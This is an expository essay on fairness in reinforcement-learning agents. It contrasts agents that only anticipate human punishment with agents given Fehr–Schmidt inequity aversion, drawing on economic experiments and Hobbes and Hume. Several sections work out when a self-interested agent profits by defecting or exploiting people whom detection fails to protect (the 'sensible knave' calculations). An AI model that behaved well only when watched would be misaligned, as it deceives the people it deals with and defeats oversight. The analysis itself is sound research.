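# Anticipating punishment or sharing fairness motives: two designs for reward-maximizing agents that deal with people

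## Fairness, costly punishment and the two kinds of agent

People care how others divide things with them, and will accept a loss to act on it. In laboratory experiments since the early 1980s, participants have turned down real money because the share offered seemed too small, and have paid to reduce the earnings of people who took advantage of a group. An artificial agent that bargains or shares resources with people has to deal with this behaviour. Its designer can give it good predictions of how people respond to unfair treatment and rely on it to avoid losing reward through those responses, or can make unequal outcomes reduce its reward directly.

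Suppose two software agents, A and B, each have 10 units to divide with a person. The person can accept the proposed split or veto it, and after a veto nobody gets anything. Both agents offer 4 and keep 6. Agent A does so because it predicts that people would veto an offer of 3 often enough to lower its expected reward. Agent B does so because its designer set its reward to its own share minus one-eighth of the square of the gap between its share and the person's. Keeping 6 leaves a gap of 2 and a reward of 5.5, while keeping 5 or 7 yields 5 and keeping all 10 yields −2.5. Agent B's best offer is therefore 4 even to a person who would have accepted 1.

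### Three games and how people play them

The split in this example is an ultimatum game, which the economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer offers part of a sum to a responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Game theorists predict what purely self-interested players would do by reasoning backwards from the last move. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. An even split can also be stable in a weaker sense, because offering half is the best reply to a responder who refuses anything less. But this stability depends on a threat that a responder who wants only money would not carry out after receiving a small offer.

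People play quite differently. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4 per cent of the sum and an average rejection rate of 16.2 per cent. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarizes several meta-analyses and puts the average offer at 41.5 per cent. Half is the most common offer, and fewer than 4 per cent of proposers offer a tenth or less. The smallest share that responders will accept averages 27.1 per cent but varies widely between individuals. The rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise, from very high for the lowest offers to very low at half the sum. Most responders reject offers of 20 per cent or less, and the overall rejection rate is only about 16 per cent mainly because proposers seldom make such low offers.

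Results vary a good deal around these averages. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite a mean offer of 26 per cent among 21 participants in Peru and 51 per cent among 11 in Japan. Even going from the smallest stakes in their data to the largest, relative to national income, lowers the predicted offer by less than 6 percentage points, though people reject offers less often when more money is at stake.

Rejection is a form of costly punishment, in which someone gives up part of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of a person who behaved unfairly. A responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 units to deprive the proposer of 8. Researchers disagree about why people do this. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* distinguishes two main accounts. The first is that people have preferences about what others receive, and want either bad behaviour punished or outcomes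 made more equal. The rival account is that anger overrides whatever preferences they have.

The generosity of proposers is just as hard to interpret. It might come from a wish to be fair or from fear of rejection, and the dictator game exists largely to distinguish these motives. One player, the dictator, splits a sum and the other cannot reject the split, so a self-interested dictator keeps everything. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton reasoned in 1994 that if fairness alone explained ultimatum offers, dictators should give as much as proposers do. They found that dictators give significantly less.

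*Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, repeats this comparison on a larger scale. It covers 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results from experiments with closely matched rules, in which anonymous strangers played for real money and no one earned the right to propose. The average ultimatum offer was 41.5 per cent and the average dictator gift 25.3 per cent, or 42.6 and 30.6 per cent after correction for publication bias. These averages suggest that people would still give about 60 to 72 per cent of a typical ultimatum offer if the responder could not reject it. The rest seems intended to avoid rejection. The proportion is rough because the two sets of results come mostly from different experiments. It also differs greatly by place. At the highest level of economic development in the data, the model predicts ultimatum offers of 38.3 per cent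 and dictator gifts of 20.6 per cent. At the lowest level, it predicts 42.5 and 36.5 per cent, and the difference between the games is no longer statistically significant.

Dictator gifts are also an imperfect measure of fairness. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the data behind Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) and found that people give less if the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. How much dictators give therefore seems to depend partly on which options the experimenter offers them.

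The public goods game extends the problem from pairs to groups. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, contributor or not. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

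20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of the group).

Each contributed token costs its owner a net 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6. Everyone ends with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. But a single free rider who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three players contribute theirs ends with 44 and leaves them with 24 each, so self-interested players contribute nothing.

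Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the first stage. Punishing cost the punisher between 1 token for a single point and 30 tokens for ten. If players are purely self-interested, the second stage should change nothing, because no one will pay to punish without a return, and so no one has punishment to fear. To rule out punishment as an investment in the target's future behaviour, Fehr and Gächter reshuffled some of the groups every round. Players in those groups had a chance of less than 0.05 per cent of meeting the same three people in the next round.

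People punished anyway, and more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. Without the punishment stage, between 53 and 75 per cent of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With it, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of the endowment, and in groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of participants contributed everything in the last round. The meta-analysis *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) also found punishment more effective when the same group keeps interacting than in one-off or reshuffled groups.

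Punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group worse off, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. In the main round of experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment. Average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes fully. The effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent in some settings to a loss of 44 per cent in others, and the best single predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to each other. An agent that provokes punishment can therefore reduce the whole group's earnings as well as its own.

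Nearly all of these benchmarks describe people dealing with people, who may treat an artificial proposer differently. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate every whole-pound division of £10 in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate whether it was made by a person or by a language model acting for a person. But they rated a gift of £4 about 0.21 points lower when it came from the model, the largest difference for any of the eleven splits. A second study, which used the ultimatum game with participants in the United States, found no reliable difference between how appropriate people thought it was to reject a low offer from a model and from a person. People seem to apply the same fairness norm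 to machines, but to be somewhat less tolerant when a machine falls short of it.

### The two designs

Both agents in the opening example are reinforcement learners. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer sets a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes the expected value of

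*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward now and *r*₁ the reward one step later. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 10 units three steps ahead weighs 7.29 today; with γ at 0.5 it weighs 1.25. This matters for fairness because punishment comes after the unfair act. An agent with a low discount factor may predict retaliation perfectly well and take the larger share regardless.

A punishment-anticipating agent's reward is its own payoff alone. It treats people fairly only as far as it predicts that unfairness will reduce that payoff. In the ultimatum game, it needs to predict the acceptance curve, which is the probability that a responder accepts an offer of a given size. Such an agent may have a very detailed model of what people consider fair, but the model only informs its choices and is not part of its reward.

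An inequity-averse agent is one whose reward falls when its payoff differs from that of others, whether or not anyone can punish it. The designer achieves this with an intrinsic reward, a term added inside the agent to the payoff the environment gives. This term subtracts α for each unit by which others are ahead of the agent (disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy) and β for each unit by which the agent is ahead of others (advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt). In the best-known version, the Fehr–Schmidt utility function, both rates are constant. Each unit a dictator gives away lowers its payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it gives half if β is above one half and nothing if β is below. Agent B settles on 4 because its loss per unit rises as the gap widens.

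Both designs maximize reward, and neither is more rational than the other. Fairness affects a punishment-anticipating agent through its predictions about people, and an inequity-averse agent through its reward. Predictions are still useful to an inequity-averse agent, because its reward includes its own payoff, which a veto reduces to zero. Against a person who refuses anything below half, agent B would therefore offer 5.

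### Why a fair offer does not identify the design

As long as the person can always veto, an observer who sees only the offers cannot tell agent A from agent B. Any offer that is best for an agent with the guilt term is also best for an agent that maximizes only its own payoff, given some set of predictions about rejection. Seeing more offers under the same rules doesn't help. An observer who knows how often people actually reject offers can check whether the agent gives more than the risk of rejection justifies. But giving more is only weak evidence of a fairness motive, because a self-interested agent might also do it out of caution or because it overestimates the risk.

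In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A player can punish a defection by defecting in a later round, so a defection in round ten can't be punished. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, then dropped to zero in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 per cent and still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten. A test that stopped at round nine would have missed this difference, the sharpest between the two models. Neither model is a pure case of either design, and Affonso allows that the Claude models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

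The choice between the designs depends on four questions. The first is what each agent does when punishment is impossible. Without the veto, agent A keeps all 10 units, while agent B still gives 4. The second is how each agent behaves under distribution shift, when the conditions in which it acts differ from those in which it was trained. Agent A's conduct depends on the accuracy of its predictions, which may be out of date for new people, stakes or rules. Agent B's aversion to inequality stays the same, even where people have a different idea of a fair share.

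People can exploit both agents. A person who reliably rejects any offer below 7 can get 7 from agent A, and a person who hides part of what they own can get larger transfers from agent B. Agent A will also take what it can from anyone who cannot retaliate.

Finally, a fair outcome may not reveal any motive at all. An agent trained on records of human behaviour might offer 4 or 5 units out of 10 because people in those records do, without predicting a veto or losing any reward by being ahead. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, at or a little above the human average. We would expect offers in that range from an agent that was anticipating a veto, averse to inequity or imitating people.

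## The case for an agent that only anticipates punishment

### The expected-payoff rule

A punishment-anticipating agent can settle on an offer of 4 out of 10 without any standard of what is fair. All it needs is an estimate of the acceptance curve, *p*(*x*), where *x* is the offer. After an acceptance the agent keeps 10 − *x*, and after a rejection it gets nothing, so its expected payoff is

(10 − *x*) · *p*(*x*).

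The agent chooses the offer that maximizes this product. In the invented example below, the probability of acceptance rises from 15 per cent for an offer of 1 to 100 per cent for an offer of 5.

| Offer | Agent keeps | Probability of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.90 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

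A purely selfish agent therefore offers 4. Compared with offering 3, this costs one more unit nine times in ten, or 0.90 on average, but it raises the chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points, which is worth 1.75 on a share of 7. Offering 5 instead of 4 would cost a full unit and raise the chance of acceptance by only 10 points, which is worth 0.60 on a share of 6. Offers above 5 give away more money without raising the chance of acceptance, which is already certain at 5.

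How generous the agent looks depends on how steeply acceptance rises with the offer. If acceptance rose in a straight line from zero at an offer of 0 to certainty at 5, the expected payoff would be (10 − *x*) · *x*/5, which is largest at an offer of 5, half the total. If a fifth of responders accepted even an offer of 0 and acceptance rose evenly from there to certainty at 5, the best offer would be about 4.4. Rejection rates in human experiments also fall in roughly a straight line as offers increase, so an agent with no interest in fairness may have reason to offer about as much as people do.

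When the agent knows the responder's minimum, the curve becomes a step and the best offer is the minimum itself. Some people seem to follow the same logic. In *Fear of rejection or concern for fairness*, proposers learned the smallest offer their responder would accept, and a high percentage offered close to it. The paper concludes that fear of rejection, rather than concern for fairness, accounted for the positive offers. This is reasonable evidence, though a proposer who learns that someone would accept 2 might also conclude that 2 is fair enough for that person.

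### Retaliation in later rounds

A veto takes effect at once, but much of the punishment that people inflict comes later, when they stop cooperating with someone who has treated them badly. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same two players. Suppose that each earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. The agent's partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. They usually write the discount factor as δ rather than γ.

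An agent that always cooperates earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now, and goes on defecting because the partner will never cooperate again, earns

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. An agent that defects gains 2 units today and loses 2 units in every later round, so it cooperates if it values all the later rounds together at least as much as the present one. Northwestern University's lecture notes, *Chapter 14*, derive the same threshold for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the gain and the loss per round are both 1.

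Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is milder. The Northwestern University notes also cover a partner who defects for a fixed number of rounds and then forgives. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least about 0.62 if the punishment lasts two rounds and about 0.54 if it lasts three. These figures also hold for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the gain from a defection is again equal to the loss from each round of punishment. All these results assume that the players do not know of a last round, since a selfish player who knew of one would defect in it and, reasoning backwards, in every round before it.

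Partners also miss things. Let *q* be the probability that the partner notices a given defection. The agent still gains 2 for certain, but now suffers the later loss only with probability *q*. Cooperation pays if

*q* · 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the required detection rate is about 11 per cent, so a patient agent has reason to cooperate even with a partner who misses eight defections out of nine. The required rate falls to about 1 per cent at 0.99 and rises to two-thirds at 0.6. Below 0.5 it exceeds 100 per cent, so the agent will defect even if its partner detects every defection.

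The 11 per cent figure favours the design partly because the partner is so harsh. A partner who forgives after two rounds would have to notice about 58 per cent of defections to deter the same agent. If the partner also mistakes cooperation for defection with probability *f*, the agent may lose the relationship whatever it does. It then has less to gain by behaving well, and the condition becomes *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2*f*. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, false alarms in 5 per cent of rounds raise the required detection rate from 11 to 21 per cent.

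Laboratory results suggest that noise has a similar effect on people. Evans and Sesmero, in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that random variation in payoffs reduced cooperation in an indefinitely repeated game. Their evidence suggests that players misjudged what their partners had done, which made it harder to answer defection with defection. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that participants earned less as the signal of past behaviour became noisier, but that at high noise they earned more than the theoretical maximum. People may therefore cooperate more than the threat of retaliation can support, and more than an agent that only anticipates punishment would.

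### Learning fairness from one's own payoff

A designer would seldom write these rules by hand. A reinforcement learner can discover by trial and error that unfairness reduces its reward, and there is some evidence that it needs no reward beyond its own payoff to do so. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two software players learned the ultimatum game by Q-learning, a method in which the learner keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. Each player was rewarded only for its own payoff. Proposers could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the sum, and responders set their minimum acceptable offer at one of the same three values. The players swapped roles every round and could base their choices on what had happened in the previous round.

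When the players put a high value on future rewards (a high discount factor) and revised their estimates slowly, most pairs settled on equal splits. Players with a low discount factor settled on the low offer and the low minimum. The difference comes from the responder, who loses the current deal by holding out for half but sometimes leads the proposer to raise the offer. Once the offer rises, both players earn a steady reward for staying at half. If the proposer does not raise it, the responder goes back to accepting less. A short-sighted responder has no reason to hold out, because the benefit comes later. Nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 10 per cent, compared with about four-fifths at 25 per cent and only about half at 45 per cent. The pattern was much the same when one player always proposed, so it does not depend on proposers expecting to be responders in the next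 round.

Other self-interested learners have settled on unfair splits. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), ordinary reinforcement learning for both players produced a proposer that made unfair offers and a responder that accepted any split. The short-sighted players of Zheng and colleagues behaved in much the same way. A selfish proposer makes fair offers only to the extent that its responder refuses unfair ones. This is less of a problem for an agent that deals with people, many of whom already refuse low offers. But the researchers measured the fair splits in *Decoding fairness* after 100 million rounds, in a game with three possible offers. No person would play that long, so an agent for practical use would have to learn most of its predictions from records of human behaviour or from simulated partners.

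### What recommends the design

The designer of a punishment-anticipating agent does not have to define fairness. People disagree about whether a fair split is an equal one or should reflect need, effort or prior ownership. The designer of an inequity-averse agent has to take a position on this in advance and decide whose payoffs to compare, in what units, and how much weight to give a gap. Any mistake in these choices becomes part of the agent's objective. A punishment-anticipating agent can leave these questions to the people it deals with, who apply their own standards when they accept or refuse an offer, and it can observe their responses.

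Because the agent chooses the offer with the highest expected reward, it adapts to local norms, provided that it correctly estimates the acceptance curve, which is how likely people are to accept each offer. Average offers in ultimatum experiments have ranged from about a quarter of the sum in some societies to more than half in others. Where people accept 2 units out of 10 95% of the time but accept 1 only 50% of the time, the agent offers 2. Where people refuse anything below half, it offers 5, without any change to its design. The drawback is that it offers little to people who expect little. They may accept 2 because they think it fair, or because they are poor or used to bad treatment, and the acceptance curve is the same in each case.

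The agent also doesn't give up reward out of envy. Imagine an agent that loses one unit of reward for every unit by which the other player is ahead. If someone offers it 3 out of 10, the gap is 4 and its reward from accepting is −1, so it rejects the offer and all 10 units are lost. A punishment-anticipating agent takes the 3. The public goods experiments showed that punishment often loses groups more than it gains them, which is one argument for an agent that never punishes for its own sake. If the agent expects to meet the same proposer again, it can still refuse a low offer to get better ones later, as the far-sighted learners did. In a single meeting, though, a proposer who knows that it accepts anything will offer it next to nothing.

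Perhaps the most practical argument is that people can steer the agent by changing its incentives. The agent in the worked example expects 5.40 from an offer of 4 and 5.00 from an even split. A fine of half a unit on every accepted offer of less than half would reduce the expected payoff from an offer of 4 to 0.90 × 5.5, or 4.95, so the agent would offer 5. A regulator could work this out beforehand without knowing anything about the agent's character. In general, the fine multiplied by the probability of detection should exceed the gain from the offence. A breach worth 6 units that inspectors catch one time in ten needs a fine of more than 60.

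This approach to control dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the philosopher David Hume advised that constitutions should treat every man as a knave who cares only for private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public (quoted in Pigden, *A 'Sensible Knave'?*). Hume did not believe that most people were knaves, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. The maxim is true in fact of a punishment-anticipating agent, so institutions built on Hume's advice should suit it. However, defenders of the design may overlook that someone has to decide what is fair before setting the incentives. A fine on splits below half, for example, works only because someone has decided that half is fair. The more the agent's good behaviour depends on deliberate incentives rather than on the reactions of the people it deals with, the more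 its overseers need the definition of fairness that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The overseers also have to provide incentives for all the cases that matter, because trained agents can learn to exploit trust wherever doing so increases their reward.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave the philosophical form of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature". His opponent is the Foole, who grants that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one is called injustice, but doubts that injustice is always against reason. The Foole argues that if it is rational for everyone to pursue their own good, then it seems rational to break a covenant whenever doing so brings a benefit, especially one so great that the offender no longer needs to fear the power of others.

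Hobbes accepts the Foole's standard of self-interest and argues that keeping covenants meets it. He limits the question to cases where the other party has already performed or where some power exists to compel performance. First, he argues that if an act tends towards a person's destruction as far as anyone could foresee, a lucky accident that turns it to their benefit does not make it reasonable. Second, nobody can survive by their own strength alone where there is no common power to keep the peace, so everyone needs confederates. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that they think it reasonable to deceive those who help them. Others will admit or keep them in their society only by mistake, and nobody can reasonably rely on such mistakes for their safety.

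*Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this reply as an early version of the repeated-game argument. The Foole considers a single exchange, in which a person whose partner has already performed gets 3 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it, while Hobbes considers the whole series of exchanges that the breach puts at risk. The entry also describes how a community might enforce agreements among people who seldom meet twice. Each member keeps their word with anyone who has a clean record, and defects against anyone who has ever cheated a partner with a clean record. After a single breach, the offender loses the cooperation of every future partner, including strangers, and not just that of the person they cheated.

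The argument depends on what others can see and on how much the offender needs them. Hobbes treats a breach as a declaration, but a breach can be secret. To punish it, members of a community have to know who is guilty, which becomes less likely as the community grows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Repeated games also have many stable patterns of behaviour, some of which allow occasional cheating. The argument would not apply to an agent that needed no allies, because Hobbes assumes that everyone needs them. He has only a partial answer to this, which is that a rebel who seizes a throne could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

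Hobbes holds that just actions done from this kind of self-interest make a person guiltless but not just. A just person, in his account, takes care that all their actions are just, while someone who refrains from injustice out of fear follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". Defenders of the punishment-anticipating design can accept this description of their agent, since they want only guiltless conduct from it.

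### Hume's sensible knave

A century later, Hume put the objection in its most difficult form, in section 9 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Unlike the Foole, who argues openly for injustice and hopes to win kingdoms, Hume's sensible knave agrees that honesty is a good general policy and that society could not survive without respect for property. But a particular act of dishonesty may add a good deal to his fortune without doing society any noticeable harm. The wisest person might then seem to be the one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

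The knave is a punishment-anticipating agent that predicts well, so the threshold for imperfect detection determines his policy exactly. With a discount factor of 0.9, he cooperates whenever the chance of detection is above 11 per cent and defects whenever it is below. If the partner notices only 1 per cent of defections, an agent that defects until it is caught can expect a total of about 46.7 units, against 30 for one that always cooperates. The calculation already includes the likelihood that the knave will eventually be caught, so that likelihood gives him no further reason to cooperate.

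A defender can say that the knave has to know which breaches are safe. In the example, he gains 2 units of reward by defecting and loses 18 units of future reward if he is exposed. If he puts the chance of exposure at 5 per cent, he expects to come out 1.1 units ahead. If the true chance is 20 per cent, he loses 1.6 on average. His mistakes won't cancel out, because he acts only on the opportunities that look safe, and these disproportionately include ones where he has underestimated the risk. An agent with unreliable estimates may therefore earn more by keeping to the general rule than by looking for exceptions. Hume similarly observes that human knaves mean to cheat in moderation and in secret, but give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good.

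This reply is sound but weaker than it looks. Pigden points out that the downfall of overconfident knaves does not show that cautious knavery fails. He also argues, using Jane Austen's characters, that power and social position often protect people from the consequences of treating others badly. A knave who behaves decently towards his equals and superiors can exploit those below him without losing any esteem he needs. Artificial agents pose a further difficulty, because the risk of misjudgement restrains an agent only while its judgement is poor. As its predictions improve, it can find more exceptions that really are safe. The designer might respond with a large safety margin, such as having the agent treat every chance of detection as at least 20 per cent. That would work, but the agent would then be keeping its agreements because of a belief that its designer knows is sometimes false.

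Another possible reply is to change how the agent chooses. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed constrained maximization, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A constrained maximizer does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs, even when it could gain by defecting. It reverts to ordinary selfish play with anyone it expects to defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two constrained maximizers get 2 each, while any pair that includes an ordinary maximizer gets 1 each, so even a purely selfish agent has reason to adopt the disposition. This holds only if each player can tell what kind of player the other is, and critics doubt that people can. An ordinary maximizer who passed for a constrained one would still get 3 by defecting against a constrained maximizer.

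Hume admits that it is difficult to find an answer that would satisfy the knave. He relies instead on the fact that most people are not knaves. They dislike treachery too much for profit to outweigh it, and their happiness depends partly on being able to think well of their own conduct. Annette Baier, in her response to Gauthier's reading of Hume, argues that prudence favours people with this psychology continuing to abhor secret dishonesty. For example, a person who would get 3 by breaking a promise and 2 by keeping it will keep it if breaking it brings guilt that subtracts more than 1. But a punishment-anticipating agent's reward includes no penalty for guilt, and a designer who added one would be building a different kind of agent.

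## The case for an agent that dislikes unequal outcomes

Hume thought that most people lose something by cheating even if nobody finds out. The guilt term gives an artificial agent a similar loss, but if the designer sets the term too low, the agent behaves exactly like a selfish one.

### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

The usual starting point is a formula that two economists wrote to describe people. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share fairly in ultimatum games and pay to punish free riders, but pursue their own gain in competitive markets. They assumed that some people care only about money, while others also dislike being ahead or behind. In a group of *n* players, player *i* has the utility

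*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) · Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) · Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where *x*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over all the other players *j*. The first sum counts only those who are ahead of player *i*, and the second only those who are behind. Dividing by *n* − 1 turns the sums into averages, so that envy and guilt do not grow simply because the group is larger. Suppose that two players have 8 and 2 units, and that both have an α of 1 and a β of 0.25. The richer player's utility is 8 − 0.25 × 6, or 6.5, and the poorer player's is 2 − 6, or −4.

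Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β below 1, since a player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw a unit away to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on α, the rate for envy. A player who is behind will give up 1 unit to reduce the other's payoff by (1 + α)/α units, which is 2 units at an α of 1 and only 1.25 at an α of 4.

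### How much envy and guilt it takes to change behaviour

In the ultimatum game, let the sum be 1 and the responder's share *s*. If *s* is below one half, the proposer is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting gives the responder a utility of

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*).

Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and no gap between them, so the responder's utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts only if *s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter of the sum when α is 0.5, a third when α is 1 and four-ninths when α is 4. It approaches but never reaches one half as α grows. The responder accepts any offer of half or more, because it can remove a gap in its own favour only by destroying the whole sum, and with β below 1 its share is worth more to it than avoiding the guilt.

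A dictator who gives away a share *s* of up to one half has the utility

(1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)*s*.

The dictator's reward rises with the amount given, *s*, if β is above one half and falls if β is below it, so the dictator gives either half or nothing. A dictator with 10 units and a β of 0.4 gets a reward of 10 − 4, or 6, from keeping everything and 5 from an even split. It therefore gives nothing, even though guilt lowers its reward by 4 units, and an observer could not distinguish it from an agent with no guilt term.

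The same reasoning applies to other games. Guilt prevents an unfair act if β is larger than the agent's gain from the act divided by the resulting increase in its lead. The table below gives this threshold for the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Fehr and Gächter's public goods game.

| Unfair act | Gain to the agent | Widening of its lead | β needed to prevent the act |
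|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one more unit as a dictator | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defecting against a partner who cooperates | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Withholding a token when everyone else contributes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

An agent with a β of 0.45 would cooperate with a partner who could never detect a defection, yet it would keep everything in a dictator game and contribute nothing to the common project. The designer therefore cannot call a given β fair or selfish without knowing which situations the agent will meet. Since β stays below 1, guilt never stops the agent from taking a gain that leaves everyone else with as much as before.

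Even weak guilt can help deter defection when there is some risk of punishment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a β of 0.2 halves the immediate gain from defecting, from 2 units to 1. A detection chance of about 6 per cent, instead of 11 per cent, is then enough to deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

Something similar happens in the ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt illustrate their model with a population in which 30 per cent of responders accept any offer, 30 per cent want at least a quarter of the sum, 30 per cent at least a third, and 10 per cent at least four-ninths. A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which yields an expected 0.60 of the sum, against 0.56 for an offer of four-ninths. If the proposer's β exceeds 0.235, the higher offer is better. A proposer with a β of 0.3 therefore offers four-ninths in this game, but would give nothing if the responder could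 not refuse.

In the 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 per cent of dictators gave something between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt accept that this clearly refutes their prediction that dictators give either half or nothing. Their remedy is to let the loss per unit of inequality rise as the dictator's lead grows. Agent B in the opening example has a reward of this kind, which is why it gives 4 out of 10. But an agent with this kind of reward also gives nothing if the loss is small enough. If agent B lost one-fortieth of the squared gap instead of one-eighth, its best choice would be to keep all 10 units.

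Competition can also make the fairness terms irrelevant. In an experiment by Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir (1991), nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept or reject the highest. In all four countries where it was run, the responder was getting essentially the whole sum after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this result for any values of α and β. No proposer can prevent an unequal outcome by holding back, because someone else will make the deal. Even a very inequity-averse proposer therefore does better by outbidding the rest. Designers should not expect an inequity-averse agent to bargain more gently than a selfish one in a competitive market.

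### From a utility function to a learned reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the Fehr–Schmidt function into an intrinsic reward for reinforcement learners. An intertemporal social dilemma is a game in which defecting benefits each player who does it in the short run but leaves the group worse off later, as when people overfish a lake.

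The original function compares final payoffs, whereas players in a long game collect rewards at different moments. If one agent picks an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, a comparison at each step would register first guilt and then envy between two agents with the same total. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player *j* a smoothed reward trace,

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ · *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*),

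where *r*ⱼ(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, γ is the discount factor and λ is a further setting that controls how quickly past rewards fade. The agent compares traces instead of rewards, and in a game with *N* players it receives

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *r*ᵢ(*t*) − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ⱼ(*t*) − *e*ᵢ(*t*), 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ᵢ(*t*) − *e*ⱼ(*t*), 0).

After trying a range of values, they got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. In a one-shot dictator game, a β of 0.05 is a tenth of what it takes to make an agent give anything. It can matter here because the agent pays for the same lead again at every step. One unit of reward adds 1 to the trace when it arrives, γλ a step later, (γλ)² after that, and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − γλ) in all. If the agent stays ahead of everyone throughout, the total guilt charge on that unit is roughly

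β/(1 − γλ),

ignoring discounting and the end of the episode. With γλ at 0.9, a β of 0.05 has a total weight of 0.5, and with γλ at 0.95 the weight is 1. In the second case, a further apple eventually costs the agent as much in guilt as the apple is worth. Discounting lowers the figure somewhat, to about 0.84 if γ is 0.99. The charge also stops once the others catch up, so an agent that is only briefly ahead pays much less.

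This makes β hard to interpret on its own. A designer who lengthened the agent's memory without changing β would also make the agent more averse to being ahead, possibly so averse that it refused harmless gains.

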